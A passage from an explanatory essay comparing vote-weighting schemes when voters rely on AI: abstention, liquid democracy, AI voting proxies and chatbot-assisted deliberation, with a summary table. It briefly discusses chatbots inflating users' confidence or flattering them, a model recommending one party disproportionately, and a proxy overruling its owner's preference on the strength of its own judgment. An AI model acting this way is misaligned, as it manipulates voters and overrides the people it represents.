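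Partial abstention can also correct an existing inequality. In one of Strnad's examples, a voter who is right 73 percent of the time owns 27,000 of 30,000 votes. The other 3,000 voters have one vote each, judge independently and are right 52.5 percent of the time. If the largest owner casts all her votes, she decides alone. If she casts only ten, the group is right 99.7 percent of the time.

These gains depend heavily on people knowing how good their judgment is. Suppose a chatbot convinces one of the four residents that she is right 95 percent of the time, when she is still right only 60 percent of the time. She then casts a larger vote than the engineer, and the panel's accuracy falls from 90 to 67 percent, well below the figure for equal votes. Furniturewala and colleagues' findings on chatbot explanations and confidence suggest that this could happen, though confidence was a better guide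 to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment.

Voters also have to care more about finding the right answer than about winning. Strnad concedes that some will ignore this common aim and use their full voting weight, which gives them more influence than those who hold back. Voters who share a source would also have to divide its weight among themselves, but few chatbot users would know how many other voters had asked the same model.

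Towns already allow a simpler version, since anyone can leave a question blank. Abstaining on a technical question can serve the public, because extra voters don't always make a group more accurate. Strnad cites a result by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan for groups with an odd number of members and equal votes. Adding two independent voters is guaranteed to help if their log-odds weights add up to more than the best existing member's. If that member is right 90 percent of the time, two newcomers who are each right more than 75 percent of the time will help, but weaker ones may do harm. However, a resident who abstains because she knows little about cooling systems also gives up her say over the desert. Partial abstention therefore works better in a separate vote on the facts.

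### Giving a vote to someone else

A voter can also give her vote to someone she trusts, which Strnad calls transfer delegation. In liquid democracy, each recipient can pass the vote on to someone else, and the original voter can take it back at any time. Its supporters hope to combine the control of direct democracy with the expertise of elected representatives.

Delegating well takes a different skill from judging one's own competence. A voter has to know how competent other people are and, if they can pass her vote on, how well they choose delegates. Strnad shows that most voters would also need to know who else was going to vote, and how many votes each person would cast, to be sure of helping the group.

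Delegation can easily concentrate too many votes in too few people. If Strnad's 3,000 voters all gave their votes to the one person who was right 73 percent of the time, the group's accuracy would fall from 99.7 to 73 percent. Although she is a much better judge than any of them, accuracy would fall because the group would lose 3,000 independent pieces of weak evidence. Strnad reviews two experiments by Mooers and colleagues in which participants delegated much more often than they abstained. In the experiment that allowed a precise comparison, they delegated two to three times as often as they should have. Simple majority voting was the most accurate method, closely followed by majority voting with abstention, while liquid democracy was far behind. Hall and Miyazaki studied 250,000 votes in 18 DAOs and found that some delegates had gained considerable power.

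Delegation works better when people spread their votes among several competent delegates. Strnad proves that three steps are enough to produce the best weights if everyone coordinates, each person knows how competent some of the others are, and these overlapping circles of acquaintances connect the whole group. Those conditions seem more likely to hold in a committee than in a city. Kahng and colleagues would limit how many votes any delegate can hold, to only a handful even in an electorate of millions. But that wouldn't limit an AI's influence over the delegates. If a thousand delegates held four votes each and all followed the same model's advice, the model would in effect determine 4,000 votes.

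### AI proxies

AI Frontiers describes digital proxies that would let people delegate to software instead. Voters could decide hundreds of measures, with more options than Yes and No. Less affluent people often vote less, so a proxy that everyone could use might also make participation more equal. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that would read each bill and vote according to its owner's preferences. The owner would decide how much freedom to give the agent and when to step in. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who has expertise but works for the client.

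Proxies would make mistakes, but mistakes that are equally common on both sides rarely change the result of a large vote. If 55 percent of residents favour No and the proxies misrepresent 10 percent of people on each side, 54 percent of the votes are still No. Mistakes that favour one side are more likely to change the result. If the proxies represent every Yes supporter correctly but vote Yes for 10 percent of the No supporters, Yes wins with 50.5 percent, even though the proxies voted correctly for nearly 95 percent of residents. Atkinson and Saproza's simulation of voting advice in Germany found one-sided errors of this kind. Gemini recommended one party to far more people than the closeness formula did.

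A proxy would also need detailed information about its owner's politics, which could endanger the secret ballot. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their digital systems, and that people now care less about political privacy. This won't reassure a city employee who wants to vote against the mayor's plans. Lavi worries more that only leaders willing to give up power would introduce such a system.

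Even if a proxy correctly predicts that a resident would vote No, she hasn't made that decision herself and may never have thought about the question. AI Frontiers warns that people who come to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose their own convictions. The proxy could ask her to confirm each vote, but that would save her much less time.

Predicting a preference is also different from improving a judgment. A proxy that perfectly imitates someone who is right 60 percent of the time will also be right 60 percent of the time. Suppose a resident opposes data centres because she thinks a cooling system needs 300,000 gallons of water a day, when it needs that amount only once. A faithful proxy would vote No. A proxy designed to vote as she would if she knew the facts might vote Yes, but it would be overruling her based on its own estimate of water use. Researchers can test a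 faithful proxy by comparing its predictions with her actual votes. To test the other kind, they would have to tell her the facts and see whether she changed her mind, and by then she could cast an informed vote herself.

### Better advice before an equal vote

Good advice can reach voters without giving anyone's vote more weight. Estlund points out that people can improve a discussion without voting, so experts can be useful without extra votes. A water engineer, for example, can explain her calculations to the whole town and then cast one vote like everyone else.

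Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, put this into practice with a random sample of citizens. Participants state their opinions, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and then state their opinions again. AI tools can help with these discussions. Lavi describes the Habermas Machine, a language-model system designed to help people reach agreement, and Polis, a platform where hundreds of thousands of people can vote on one another's short statements.

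If the sample made the decision, the town would lose everyone else's information. A majority vote among 101 of Strnad's 3,000 voters, for example, would be right only about 69 percent of the time. Deliberation would have to raise the members' competence to about 0.63 to make up the difference, assuming their shared briefing material doesn't mislead them all. The people who agree to serve may also differ from those who refuse. Equality by Lot's *Lafont* (2020) reports that the philosopher Cristina Lafont criticises proposals to hand decisions to experts or to citizens chosen by lottery, calling them "shortcuts". An assembly that advises the town before a public vote leaves the decision with everyone, though it helps only the residents who hear its advice.

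Many more people could discuss a ballot measure with a chatbot. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether such conversations change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls. The study used 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting systems and how chatbots should behave. Most of the 4,088 participants were assigned to discuss some of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About a quarter talked to a model about travel instead.

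The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. The proposals that gained the most support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain the most in these conversations. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the effect probably came from discussing the policies rather than from using a chatbot. The six models had very similar effects on opinions, even though participants liked some of them much more than others.

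The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but the conversations with chatbots hardly changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may flatter its users more than a person with opposing views would, though they didn't test this. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, by contrast, even a flattering chatbot brought people's choices closer together.

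DeliberationBench makes it less likely that these models were pushing people in their own direction. But it doesn't measure whether people became more accurate, since a deliberative poll can't show which policies are correct. Experts have to choose the poll's briefing material, and a chatbot with newer information might be right to move people the opposite way from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues want regular tests of new models, and consider differences from the polls especially worrying when they benefit a model's maker. Data centres would be a good subject for such a test.

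Shared advice before an ordinary vote is the easiest option in this table for a town to try, because it requires no change to the voting rules.

| Option | What it gains | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted facts, equal values | Better estimates without extra power over aims | Separable questions and experts with track records | Whoever sorts the questions can steer the result |
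| Futarchy | Rewards accuracy without certifying anyone | An agreed measure of welfare and an active market | Rich traders distort prices, or the measure omits something important |
| Citizens choose aims, experts choose means | Expert policies with democratic goals | Rivals who expose bad expertise | Voters can't tell whether their aims were served |
| Partial abstention | The best weights without an official ranking | Voters who know their competence and want the right answer | Overconfident and partisan voters gain influence |
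| Delegation and liquid democracy | Uses what voters know about one another | Skill at choosing delegates, and votes spread among several | A few people or one AI model decide everything |
| AI voting proxies | Frequent, detailed votes with little effort | Accurate, secure and loyal proxies | Lopsided errors, and votes that nobody really decided to cast |
| Shared advice, then an equal vote | Better-informed voters under existing rules | Balanced material, varied sources and residents' time | Many voters repeat the same mistake |
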